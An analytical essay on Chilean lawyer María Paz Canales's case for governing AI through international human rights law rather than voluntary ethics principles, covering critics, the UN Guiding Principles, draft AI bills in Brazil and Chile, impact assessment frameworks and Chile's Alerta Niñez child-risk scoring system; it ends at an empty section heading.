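# María Paz Canales on human rights law and voluntary ethics principles for AI

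## Canales, ethics principles and human rights law

María Paz Canales is a Chilean lawyer who argues that states should govern artificial intelligence through international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. She accepts ethics principles as an addition to that law but not as a replacement for it. These principles are published statements of values for AI, such as fairness or transparency, and ignoring them carries no legal penalty. Canales (2020) set out this view in *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?*, in a passage headed "Ethics is not enough", and has held it since.

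### Career

Canales studied law at the University of Chile and took a master's degree in law and technology at Berkeley, according to CircleID's profile *Maria Paz Canales*. Her early work, in private practice and in universities, covered telecommunications regulation, competition, data protection and intellectual property, all fields where enforceable rules are the norm. She was part of the group that founded Derechos Digitales in 2005, according to the World Health Organization's biography *Maria Paz Canales*. The non-profit is based in Chile and works on human rights in the digital environment across Latin America. She was its executive director from 2017 to 2021 and still represented it as global policy advisor in June 2022.

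She then joined Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that tries to bring human rights into digital policy worldwide. By September 2023 she was its Head of Legal, Policy and Research, and its page *Maria Paz Canales* now lists her as Head of Policy and Advocacy. The move changed her audience more than her argument. At Derechos Digitales she wrote about Latin American governments that were introducing automated systems in welfare offices, courts and prosecutors' work, while Global Partners Digital deals mostly with international negotiations. Its paper *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) credits its proposals partly to experience of the talks on a Council of Europe AI treaty and on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

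### Ethics principles before 2020

When Canales wrote her 2020 chapter, companies, ministries and professional bodies had spent several years publishing lists of values for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich searched for documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and coded the values in each. They found 84 documents, 88 per cent of which had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities and research institutes, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional societies. The issuers include Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Sony, Telefónica, the French data protection authority and a committee of the UK House of Lords. In 24 of the documents, the issuer addressed only its own circle, such as its members or employees.

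Five values occur in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), the avoidance of harm, or "non-maleficence" (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No value occurs in all of them. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers differed on how to interpret each value, why it mattered, which issues and actors it concerned and how to put it into practice. The documents also left unclear which value should prevail in a conflict and who should enforce the values. Some issuers called for a right to appeal, redress or remedy, which the researchers coded under justice, but a published principle does not give anyone a right to go to court.

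Organisations in the United States produced 20 of the documents and those in the United Kingdom produced 14, while no South American or African country was represented except through international bodies. Latin America was adopting AI while others wrote the principles for it. Canales reported that Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay were all designing or starting to carry out national AI strategies at the time.

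Canales took her figure of "more than 80" sets of principles and standards from the survey, and asked whether drafting another was worth the effort. Six months later, in *A Humanistic and Ethical Approach to AI*, a talk to a workshop in Brazil, Canales (2020) put the number at about 100. These counts date from 2019 and 2020, before UNESCO adopted the best-known text of this type, its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in November 2021.

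Ethics documents and human rights documents overlap more than their names suggest. The 84 documents include the Toronto Declaration, a text on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning from the human rights groups Access Now and Amnesty International. But the declaration's focus on human rights was unusual. In *AI governance and human rights*, a research paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Jones (2023) observed that many sets of AI principles do not mention human rights at all, and that of those that do, only about 15 per cent use them as a framework.

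UNESCO's Recommendation is harder to classify, and Canales has not treated it consistently. Her CircleID essay, *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like?* (2023), gives it as an example of an approach "grounded purely in ethics". That seems too strong. The Recommendation puts human rights first among its values, as Chatham House points out. In her slides *Democracy and fundamental rights*, Canales had herself shown Brazilian legislators a passage from it that asks states to investigate and redress the harm AI systems cause, with strong enforcement mechanisms. But the Recommendation is soft law, which states are expected to follow but are not legally bound by, and in that respect it does resemble the ethics principles.

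### International human rights law

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The Declaration was not a treaty, but in 1966 states agreed on two covenants that put most of its contents into binding form. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as life, liberty, privacy, expression, assembly and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and social security. Later treaties protect particular groups, including women, children and people with disabilities. There are also regional treaties, such as the American Convention on Human Rights. Every state has joined at least some of the core treaties.

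A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and customary rules bind states more generally. States must respect rights, so their own officials may not violate them. They must protect rights by taking reasonable steps to stop others, including companies, from violating them. They must also fulfil rights through positive action, such as running schools or setting up courts that people can use. These duties do not depend on the technology involved. A welfare office that refuses a benefit on the strength of a computed score has the same duties to the claimant as an office that refuses it by hand. This is what Canales means when she writes that the framework already applies to AI.

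A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. States may restrict many others, but only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Chatham House illustrates this test with the right of peaceful assembly in Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If it has, the Committee asks whether the interference was lawful, and then whether it was necessary for and proportionate to one of the aims listed in the article, such as public safety or the rights of others.

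In a hypothetical case, police run live facial recognition on a protest march. Some people will stay at home for fear of being identified, so the scanning interferes with their right to assemble. If no law permits it, the state fails the test. If a law permits it, the police must still show that the scanning serves a listed aim, that less intrusive policing would not have served that aim as well, and that the gain justifies scanning thousands of people they don't suspect of anything.

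For Canales, whether an AI system deserves trust depends more on whether it passes this test than on which ethical principle its makers have chosen to affirm. Courts have refined the test over decades, so it has more content than a bare appeal to fairness, but it still leaves room for judgement. Chatham House concludes that human rights law does not forbid facial recognition that is properly configured and constrained, where there are good safety or security reasons for using it. Global Partners Digital applies the same reasoning in *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement without a named author, and concludes that biometric mass surveillance should be prohibited. The two conclusions are compatible, since a search for one missing person is not mass surveillance, but someone still has to decide at what point the use of facial recognition becomes mass surveillance.

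### The UN Guiding Principles

Companies build most of the AI systems that worry Canales, and the human rights treaties are addressed to states. The main attempt to fill that gap is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They have three parts:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuses by companies, through laws, policies and enforcement. This restates an obligation that states already have under human rights law.
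- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. They should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through business partners. An AI developer therefore has to look at what its customers do with a model as well as at its own conduct.
- People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to remedy, such as a reversed decision, compensation or an end to the practice. The routes include courts, other state bodies and companies' own complaint procedures.

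The companies' responsibility is not in itself a legal duty, because the Guiding Principles are soft law and create no new obligations in international law. A company that ignores them breaches no treaty, and nobody can sue it on the Principles alone. It has a legal duty only where legislation creates one, such as a statute on data protection, discrimination or due diligence. Global Partners Digital kept to this distinction in 2023, when it wrote that states "are obliged" and that companies "have a responsibility". Its 2026 statement on prohibitions dropped the distinction and described human rights law as "binding both states and companies", which is wrong as an account of the Guiding Principles.

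Canales's contrast between binding human rights law and voluntary ethics principles holds without qualification for governments' use of AI. For private developers, both are voluntary until a state legislates. The Guiding Principles still offer more than a company's own list of values, because they refer to rights that states have already agreed on and rest on a legally binding state duty. But this is a difference of degree, which helps explain why Canales always couples human rights law with a demand for regulation.

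Two procedures from this framework recur in her work. Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which an organisation identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its harm to human rights. A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of how a particular system or project affects people's rights, ideally done before anyone uses it and repeated afterwards. Practitioners are not always sure when to use each. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports that the question came up in the latest round of assessments at the Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation concerned with technology, privacy and free expression. In her 2020 chapter, Canales notes that Derechos Digitales had ties to the B-Tech Project, through which the UN human rights office works on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies, and asks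 for more Latin American voices in the project.

### Main texts and talks

Canales writes both alone and with others, and her employers publish on the same subjects without naming an author. Global Partners Digital issued the 2026 statement on prohibitions under its own name, as it did a framework of 30 June 2026 for assessing the human rights impact of digital public infrastructure, although it lists the framework among her work.

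- 25 March 2020: *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?*, a chapter on automated decisions in Latin America. Hers alone, though she makes its proposal for impact assessments in the name of Derechos Digitales.
- 5 October 2020: *A Humanistic and Ethical Approach to AI*, a talk at a workshop on survey methodology held by NIC.br, the organisation that runs Brazil's internet domain registry. Hers alone.
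- 2022: a report in Spanish on AI and participation, which TecScience cites. Co-written with Hernández and de Souza.
- 9 June 2022: *Democracy and fundamental rights*, a presentation to the commission of jurists that was preparing an AI bill for Brazil's Senate. Hers alone. The commission's chair had opened the session, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), by noting criticism of an earlier bill as a set of vague principles.
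- September 2023: *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like?* Global Partners Digital published it on 19 September without a byline, and CircleID carried a shorter version a week later under her name alone. The five principles in it are the organisation's.
- October 2023: *Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos*, slides on a pending bill, most likely Chile's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023). Hers alone, presented for Global Partners Digital.
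- 2024: a study of how international mechanisms for governing AI affect human rights, to which a policy brief from T20 Brasil refers readers for its full findings. Co-written.
- 2 October 2026: *Finding a North Star for UN AI Governance*, a blog post that Global Partners Digital lists on her page.

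## Why Canales says ethics is not enough

### The argument of 2020

The case against relying on ethics takes up about a page of the 2020 chapter. Canales was answering experts who saw the ethical treatment of data as the way to handle the risks that automated decisions pose to rights. She referred to texts from the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Canales does not number her premises, but her reasoning comes to this:

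1. Latin American governments are introducing automated systems that help to decide who gets social protection, how legal disputes end and whether people facing prosecution go free.
2. The systems are opaque, and the people subject to them, who are often vulnerable already, cannot refuse them, appeal or claim reparation.
3. The data behind the systems carry past discrimination into future decisions.
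4. States already owe these people rights under national constitutions and human rights treaties.
5. Ethics does not satisfy those obligations, because rights need rules that make them effective.
6. Ethics is therefore a starting point, and states must regulate any technology that fundamentally affects the exercise of rights.

The claim that people cannot appeal has the least support in the chapter. Canales's examples are Alerta Niñez in Chile, Prometea in Argentina, which deals with legal disputes, and Prisma in Colombia, which prosecutors use to predict whether a person will reoffend. She covers all three in one sentence and does not examine what appeals each country allows. A Colombian defendant can presumably still challenge his detention before a judge, but he may never learn how Prisma reached its prediction, and so may not know what to dispute. The argument needs only this narrower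 claim, which is easier to defend.

Canales writes that the data collected in Latin America faithfully reflects societies that discriminate by gender, race, income and age, among other things. A system that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them. But she does not treat this as inevitable, and she praises the A Plus Alliance, an initiative led by Ciudadanía Inteligente, for examining data from a gender perspective so that algorithms might help to correct inequality.

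States already owe people these rights, but Canales argued in 2020 that the rights lose their effect when inscrutable systems determine more and more of what people can obtain, unless specific regulation protects them. She is more cautious in her 2023 essay, accepting tailored new obligations only where existing frameworks cannot protect rights sufficiently. By that standard, a country with strong courts and good administrative law might need few new obligations.

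Canales also combines two separate distinctions, one between voluntary and binding rules and the other between ethics and human rights. A parliament could pass a binding statute based on an ethics charter, and a company can adopt a human rights policy that nobody enforces. The opacity of the systems and the lack of appeal are reasons for binding rules of some kind, but only the existing constitutional and treaty duties are a reason to base those rules on human rights law.

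### Data protection and further principles

Governments, technologists and journalists had often asked Canales whether data protection law was enough. Part of her answer was that the region's laws had gaps. In 2020, by her account, Bolivia and Ecuador had no legal framework for personal data, and Brazil and Paraguay had no independent authority to apply theirs. Colombia's authority could not properly supervise public bodies, and Chile's could not supervise private ones. Legislators could fix all of these gaps.

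Her other reason would still hold if that problem were fixed. Many of the harms fall on whole groups and affect economic, social and cultural rights, while data protection works mainly through each person's control over her own information. Suppose a welfare agency uses an automated score to choose which households to inspect for fraud, and most of the households it selects are in one poor district. Each resident can ask for her file and may find it accurate and lawfully held. The pattern appears only when someone compares districts, which residents can't do with access only to their own files.

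The article Canales cites here, by Monique Mann and Tobias Matzner, poses a problem for her. Its title refers to the limits of anti-discrimination as well as data protection, and non-discrimination is a central human right. If existing discrimination law also misses groups newly formed by an algorithm, human rights law has the same gap. Canales would have to reply that a more collective reading of the law can close it.

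Canales thought that the existing principles, read in the light of human rights law, might already give enough guidance, and that Latin America could contribute more by working out how to assess the effects of particular systems than by writing more principles. She did not dismiss initiatives that used the language of ethics, because they could also be of practical use. She thought the Inter-American Development Bank's fAIr LAC alliance "falls short" because it concentrates on ethical data handling and privacy, but she saw enormous potential in the practical guidelines it could write for governments.

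### Complement or substitute

In her 2023 essay for CircleID, Canales discussed the harm that ethics might do, as well as the gaps it leaves. She began by acknowledging that human rights protections are often broadly worded, which makes them hard to interpret and apply to new technologies, and that AI systems are complex and opaque. These difficulties have led some organisations to propose other approaches, including ethical ones.

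Canales argues that ethics can be a useful complement to human rights law but is harmful as a substitute for it. Substituting ethics risks undermining the application of a framework whose recognition and status no alternative is likely to match. It also risks suggesting that the framework is unsuitable or insufficient, which would encourage standards that lack consensus or even contradict existing rights.

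This is the better argument for taking the content of AI rules from human rights law, because it applies even to an ethics charter that a parliament has made binding. Chatham House supports it with a comparison to the 1940s, when many people favoured "human rights" without agreeing on what the term meant. Agreement took worldwide consultation, expert work and political compromise, and Jones sees no evidence that states could agree on AI ethics more easily if they started afresh. She adds that a focus on ethics may weaken support for legislation, and that some technology companies face accusations of "ethics-washing", or adopting ethics for the sake of their reputation.

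But Canales only predicts harm from substituting ethics principles for human rights law. She gives no case of a government that cited an ethics code to avoid a human rights duty, or of a court that gave a right less weight because such a code existed. Her only example of an alternative approach, UNESCO's Recommendation, is a poor one.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

Canales voiced doubts about new principles just after UNESCO announced it would draft some. Experts from Latin America had met in São Paulo in December 2019, at the start of the consultations. She later described the finished Recommendation as purely ethical, but its text does not support that description.

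UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022, Spanish edition) describes itself in its preamble as based on international law and centred on human dignity and human rights. It names the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, both 1966 covenants and the conventions on refugees, racial discrimination, women, children and people with disabilities. It also recognises that ethical values and principles can help states develop and apply rights-based legal norms, which is very close to what Canales means by a complement.

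Her description is still partly right. UNESCO bases its approach to ethics on human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm, and draws on the ethics of science and technology. It asks governments to adopt rules for "ethical impact assessments". Canales showed the passage on these assessments, with approval, to the jurists advising Brazil's Senate, although her own list of what the law should cover began with "Human Rights Impact Assessment".

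Her mistake still matters, because neither of the dangers she describes applies to the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO asks states to carry it out in conformity with human rights law, and the General Conference adopted it, so it can hardly count as a standard without consensus. Her warning fits company charters that leave out human rights much better.

### The case for ethics

Some wrongs violate nobody's human rights. UNESCO includes animal welfare and ecosystems among the things AI may affect, and a system that let a farm keep more hens in worse conditions could be wrong even if it harmed no person. Canales does not discuss such cases, but she holds that a community should first debate what a proposed system is for, compare it with the alternatives and reject it if it would do more harm than good. Human rights law cannot settle all of that, since a lawful system may still be a bad use of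 public money. Canales leaves such questions to democratic debate, which only partly answers the defender of ethics, because the citizens who decide will still need moral arguments.

Conflicts between rights are a harder problem for Canales. The philosopher Cansu Canca, in *AI & Global Governance* (2019), an essay for the United Nations University, objected to the idea that the Universal Declaration could replace ethics. She argued that people widely agree on the Declaration, but only in general terms, and that they agree about ethics in general terms too. Almost everyone values health, education and self-government. Disputes begin when such values conflict, and the Declaration gives no guidance on how to resolve them.

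Her example is software that diagnoses disease. It can serve the right to life and to an adequate standard of living, but its developers need patients' data, which puts privacy at risk. If engineers can build it without intruding on privacy, they should do so under every moral theory. If they cannot, and patients are dying in the meantime, moral theories at least provide a way to continue. A utilitarian would look for the balance that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask what privacy requires when someone could trace anonymised data back to a patient only by sophisticated means. A social justice theorist would consider how each choice affects different parts of society.

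Chatham House answers with the test of lawfulness, necessity and proportionality, which courts keep adapting to new situations. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has developed new tests for intelligence services' bulk interception of online communications. This is a good but limited reply to Canca, because she criticized the Declaration, a list of thirty articles, and said little about the treaties and case law built on it. For her diagnostic software, a court would ask whether a law permits the use of patients' records, whether developers could use fewer records or obtain consent, and whether the medical gain justifies the remaining intrusion.

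The last of these questions is still a moral one, because the law determines who must answer it, in what order and with what reasons, but not how much loss of privacy an earlier diagnosis justifies. Canca also points out that moving from the Declaration to binding national law brings in interpretations that differ by country, which weakens the appeal to a universal standard. Canca accepts that ethical reasoning, for its part, may end with several justifiable actions, but a patient who wants her records back needs one decision from someone with the power to make it.

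Canales's texts do not explain how to resolve conflicts between rights. The 2023 essay calls for clarification of "the scope and applicability of particular rights" and for tailored obligations, but clarifying two rights separately does not settle which should prevail when they conflict. Her position could accommodate Canca's argument, with ethical reasoning informing the weighing of rights and a court or regulator making the decision, but she has not worked out how this would operate.

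### Western, individualistic and abstract

Other critics accept that AI needs common standards but doubt that those standards should be based on human rights. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha rejected the charges that human rights are too Western, too individualistic and too abstract for this purpose, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of her paper.

Smuha answers the first charge by pointing to the nations across the world that joined in the Universal Declaration. That reply is weaker than it looks, because most of Africa was under colonial rule in 1948. The later treaties are better evidence, since states from every continent have ratified them. Ethics principles are more open to the charge than human rights law because few of their issuers came from outside rich countries. UNESCO acknowledges that lower-income countries have had too little voice in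 the debate on AI ethics. Canales does not answer the charge directly. She criticises the exclusion of the global South from AI governance but treats the human rights framework as belonging to everyone.

According to the summary, Smuha answers the second charge by pointing to a side effect: people who are free, healthy and educated are more willing and able to care about the good of society. This does little for the residents of the over-inspected district, who object to how the agency treats them as a group. Canales answers more directly that human rights law can control technology to the extent that its collective dimensions receive attention alongside the individual ones, and economic, social, cultural and environmental rights count equally with the rest. In 2023 she asked for remedies for "individuals and groups". Neither text explains who may bring a claim on a group's behalf or how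 the group would prove its case.

Not all of her allies want to go that far. Chatham House accepts that there may be room for groups to enforce rights, but warns against creating a right of group privacy, whether alongside the individual right or in place of it. Jones fears that group rights could displace individual ones, and thinks that non-discrimination and due process can protect the groups that an algorithm creates. Mann and Matzner raise the question of whether they can in the title of their paper.

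In the same passage Canales makes her largest concession, that the international human rights framework "is not enough to face social justice issues". Human rights law falls short of a political aim that goes beyond states' existing legal duties, whereas she faults ethics for failing to meet those duties. A state could respect every applicant's rights in an automated welfare system and leave the region's distribution of wealth much as it was. Canales wants regulation to pursue equity and social justice as well, through public participation and impact assessment. But she does not say what a just distribution would be, and it is hard to see how anyone could without the kind of moral argument that Canca defends.

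Smuha and Canales largely agree about the abstraction of human rights. Smuha considers it an advantage because broad rights can cover situations nobody foresaw, though judges may then apply them unevenly. Broad principles can become concrete rules with use. In her abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, Smuha warns that a rights-based framework may fail without such rules, stronger enforcement and a society able to sustain rights. Canales's argument has the same practical implication, so appealing to human rights without legislating is open to much the same objection as appealing to ethics.

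### Evidence on voluntary commitments

Canales's claim that ethics needs law behind it assumes that organisations will not reliably keep promises that nobody can enforce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight commitments to the US government on the safety and security of their AI models and on public trust. The companies presented the commitments as provisional, saying they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues.

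The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether a company reports the limitations of its models, and another is whether it takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point if the documents showed it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise.

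The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had less than six months to show results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

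A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than those that already existed, so it is unclear what some companies had promised to do. A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything, since a company might have taken the same steps without it.

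These uncertainties support part of Canales's case. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the White House commitments or inform the public about them, so outsiders cannot tell which companies kept their word. The commitments were more specific than most ethics principles, yet the researchers still had to devise their own criteria for deciding whether a company had met them, so a promise of "fairness" would be even harder to check.

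The results are less informative about whether law would do better, because the study includes no comparison with companies under a binding rule. The study recommends more precise commitments, tailored to each company's role and open to public verification, all of which is possible without legislation. None of its 30 indicators measures whether a person harmed by a system can obtain a remedy, which is what matters most to Canales.

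Governments still accept such promises. The declaration from the 2026 India AI Impact Summit created no mechanism to track voluntary commitments and fell short on human rights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) describes the organisation's unease after the summit, where technology companies had adopted the language of "responsible, transparent, and accountable AI" while the host government courted their investment.

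## What binding rules should require

### Canales's advice on two bills

In June 2022, Canales addressed jurists at Brazil's Senate who had to draft a replacement for bills 5.051 of 2019, 21 of 2020 and 872 of 2021. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed bill 21. According to the chair's summary in the Senado Federal minutes, that bill favoured self-regulation, contained no absolute bans and based liability on fault.

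Bill 21 also listed transparency as a principle and then restricted it. IRIS (2022), a Brazilian research institute, told the jurists that a person could ask only whether she was dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, who operated it, and which general criteria guided it. Trade secrets limited what she could learn about the criteria. A welfare claimant might therefore learn that the office used a score but not why hers was low.

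Canales told the jurists that a law should cover human rights impact assessment, participatory design with ongoing assessment, equity, transparency, explainability, safety, liability, redress and independent oversight. She chose "equity" over "non-discrimination" because it also covers who benefits from a system. She thought liability rules should consider who controls the risk and who profits from the technology.

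Canales also wanted clear prohibitions, and she quoted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on the difference between a ban and a moratorium. The High Commissioner had called on states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and to place a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist.

Canales presented the same nine points in her October 2023 slides on what was probably the Chilean deputies' bill. She did not name the bill, but a Chilean consultant's website hosts the slides. She welcomed its ban on systems of unacceptable risk, its general transparency duties and its promotion of democratic debate about ethics. But she thought the list of high-risk systems was too short and wanted mechanisms for assessing risk. Article 10, on information, did not require anyone to disclose a system's limitations or where its data came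 from. She also asked for a review of the definition of AI and of the penalties.

### Five principles

Canales's 2023 essay for CircleID presents the five principles that Global Partners Digital had drawn up for any AI regulation:

- **Human rights law.** Rules start from existing rights, and new obligations only fill gaps.
- **Risk.** Obligations grow with the risk to people's rights. Regulators can prohibit or suspend systems that pose an unacceptable threat, such as biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance.
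- **Openness and inclusion.** Developers and users of a system explain where its training data came from, how they checked the data and how well it matches the population concerned.
- **Transparency.** Anyone who uses AI in a decision tells the person affected, even if the system only flagged the case for a human or a human reviewed its suggestion.
- **Accountability.** Liability falls on those best placed to prevent the harm, and individuals and groups can complain and obtain remedy.

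The essay is most specific about what developers should disclose. They would have to report who built the training dataset, what assumptions lay behind its labels, what type of algorithm they used, how they fine-tuned the model and how they tested it before launch. Canales accepts that disclosure costs money but regards this as part of the cost of developing a system, and she asks regulators to help small companies comply in a proportionate way.

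Canales gives the task of assessing risk to designers, developers and deployers, because they are best placed to identify it. They also have the most to lose from a bad result. She would require them to share their findings with oversight authorities and the public, but she does not say who should check the findings or what happens if a company underrates a risk. The independent oversight in her two lists for legislators would have to cover both.

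### Adoption, oversight and groundwork

In Brazil, Canales objected to treating the "guarantee of a progressive adoption of Artificial Intelligence" as a goal in itself. She thought governments should encourage AI only where there is evidence that it benefits human development. A ministry that has to adopt AI will look for places to use it, instead of starting with a problem such as child poverty and comparing software with more social workers.

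She also called human oversight "when necessary" problematic. She gave no reason on her slide, but the phrase leaves open who decides when oversight is necessary, and in practice that would often be the organisation running the system. Requiring a human every time would not be enough either. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar on the same panel, said that supervisors must understand a system's capabilities and limits and be aware that people tend to trust automated results. Canales agreed and said that both officials and the people affected need enough knowledge to make oversight work.

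More broadly, Canales claims that equity depends less on the principles an AI law affirms than on other policies, including data protection, open data, digital skills and trained public servants. She asked governments to check who is missing from their data and who lacks a device or an internet connection. A system trained on records that leave out rural families will serve them badly even if the law promises them fairness.

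The claim is plausible, but it is also an argument against AI statutes, including the kind she recommends. In 2023 she described these policies as coming before AI regulation. A legislature with limited time could decide to pass a good data protection law and train its officials first. The moratoriums she proposes are one way to protect people in the meantime.

### How an assessment works

At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Nathalie Stadelmann of the UN's B-Tech Project described human rights due diligence in four steps (transcript in IGF, *Incorporating human rights in AI Risk Management*, 2025). A company identifies possible harm from design to use, acts to reduce it, tracks whether its measures work and reports on them openly, and addresses the range of harms, starting with the most severe.

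In *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure*, Payne and Canales (2026) set out a four-stage framework, for Global Partners Digital, for assessing a single project. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as digital identity, payments and data registries, through which people reach public services.

Payne and Canales expect that the public authority responsible for a project will usually lead or commission the assessment. It should start while the authority is still defining the project's purpose and continue until the system is retired. The assessors find out what problem the system should solve, which agencies and companies will use it, and whom it may exclude. They also ask whether a less intrusive or non-digital alternative would work.

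Assessors consult the system's users, the people it leaves out, officials, suppliers, and human rights and technical experts. If they cannot reach affected people directly, they may turn to trade unions, community groups or others those people trust. Affected groups help set the scope and priorities, and the assessors explain in advance how these groups' views will influence decisions.

To measure risk, the assessors combine documents and statistics with interviews, site visits and community meetings. They check 18 suggested headings, including privacy, social security, nationality and the rights of the child. The headings come mainly from the Universal Declaration and the two 1966 covenants. The assessors should collect as little personal data as possible, because an assessment could itself expose vulnerable people to surveillance.

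Payne and Canales then judge each risk on five dimensions:

- Scope: whether it affects one service or a wide range of rights.
- Scale: whether it affects a limited group or the whole population, and whether people can refuse to use the system.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm.
- Probability: how likely the harm is.
- Proximity: how directly the system determines a decision.

None of the five dimensions measures how badly a single person suffers, so an assessor who followed the new definitions closely could give too little weight to a grave injury to a few people. The UN Guiding Principles, by contrast, use "scale" for the gravity of a harm and "scope" for the number of people affected. Payne and Canales do tell assessors to consider severity in general, but a separate dimension for it would be safer.

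The assessors also work out who is responsible. In the framework's example of a digital identity system, the government agency that specifies and runs the system causes the harm and can do most to change the outcome. A company that supplies the data exchange contributes to the harm, and a company that only uses the system to check customers' identities has a looser connection to the harm.

Each mitigation measure needs someone responsible for it and a reason to think it will reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The assessors test proposed measures with users and record the trade-offs and any dissenting views. They have to consider policy changes as well as technical fixes. For instance, if people lose benefits because a digital identity is compulsory, better software may help less than letting them use paper documents.

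The authority publishes the method, sources, findings and planned measures in plain language, while protecting confidential information. It then monitors the system through regular reviews and uses complaints as an early warning of problems.

An assessment can lead to a project being stopped at several points. Planning may show that the system is unnecessary or disproportionate. Risks in a core component that affect many rights may "advise against deployment at all". After launch, a system that has become incompatible with human rights may have to be shut down. But Payne and Canales set no threshold for any of these decisions and give nobody a veto. The framework is only guidance, so a ministry could commission an assessment, publish its damning findings and continue the project unless a law prevented it.

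### Alerta Niñez

Chile's child-risk system, Alerta Niñez, which Canales cited in 2020, shows what such an assessment would have to examine. Valderrama studied it for Derechos Digitales in *The Child Alert System* (2021), using official documents and answers to information requests after key officials refused interviews. The system scores each child's risk of having their rights violated, and municipal children's offices use the scores to decide which families to contact first. Twelve municipalities began piloting it in 2019.

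The Ministry of Social Development put the work out to tender in September 2018 and received one bid, from Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The ministry set no minimum ethical requirements and asked the bidder to identify the ethical issues. The developers recommended an ethics review and listed values such as transparency, accountability and respect for privacy. Valderrama could not establish how far the ministry had followed this advice, and the ministry had not published the working model's design or performance. This case supports Canales's argument better than most company charters do, because a public body had been given the right principles but had no obligation to act on them.

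The researchers built their prototype on records of about 3.9 million children, with 280 possible predictors from sources such as school records, benefit registers and crime data for the area around each home. They trained the models to predict contact with the state's child protection service within two years, which they used as a proxy for a violation of rights. The models worked best at predicting separation from the family. This category also included juvenile detention, so a teenager detained for an offence and a child removed by a court from an abusive home could count as the same outcome.

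The researchers found that 40 to 78 per cent of the children who were later separated from their families had been among the 5 per cent with the highest scores, depending on the model and age group. Valderrama notes that the developers did not report the rate of false positives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent of 100,000 children will be separated and that the model places 70 per cent of those 1,000 in the top group. The top group has 5,000 children, of whom 700 will be separated and 4,300 will not. Some of the 4,300 may still need help, but a case worker who took a high score as proof of danger would usually be wrong.

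Poor families have more contact with public services, so they appear more often in the data. The developers acknowledged that this could raise poor children's scores and make the models worse at detecting risk in richer homes. They were not very concerned, because a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. Families can refuse, but they may not feel free to when an official visits and says their child is at high risk. The consent form mentioned data needed for "the targeting of services" and did not explain the scores.

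Staff choose whom to contact, and officials described the score as one input among several. But in November 2020, the predictive tool had identified 56.8 per cent of the children then receiving help. Human oversight was formally in place, but how much it corrected the model is unknown. Valderrama found no public consultation on the system, though the developers had interviewed a handful of Chilean experts, including two from Derechos Digitales. He also found no known procedure for compensating a family wrongly identified as high-risk. An external audit, with funding from the Inter-American Development Bank, had not been published by the time of his report.

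No source reports a human rights impact assessment of Alerta Niñez, so this example illustrates how the 2026 framework might apply. Before the tender, the ministry would first have asked whether referrals from teachers and nurses could find the same children. It would have consulted parents, including some the state had investigated, and young people who had lived in care. The rights at stake would include privacy, equality and the rights of the child.

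Scale, one of the framework's five dimensions, would be large because the ministry planned to extend the system nationwide. The ministry could delete a score but could not undo a frightening visit or neighbours' suspicion. Proximity would be moderate because a person decides whether to call. Possible measures include a consent form that explains the score, a way to challenge the score and a published error rate for each income group. If referrals found as many children at risk as the prediction did, with fewer mistaken visits, the ministry would have a strong reason to drop the prediction and keep the support for families.

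### Whether to make assessment compulsory

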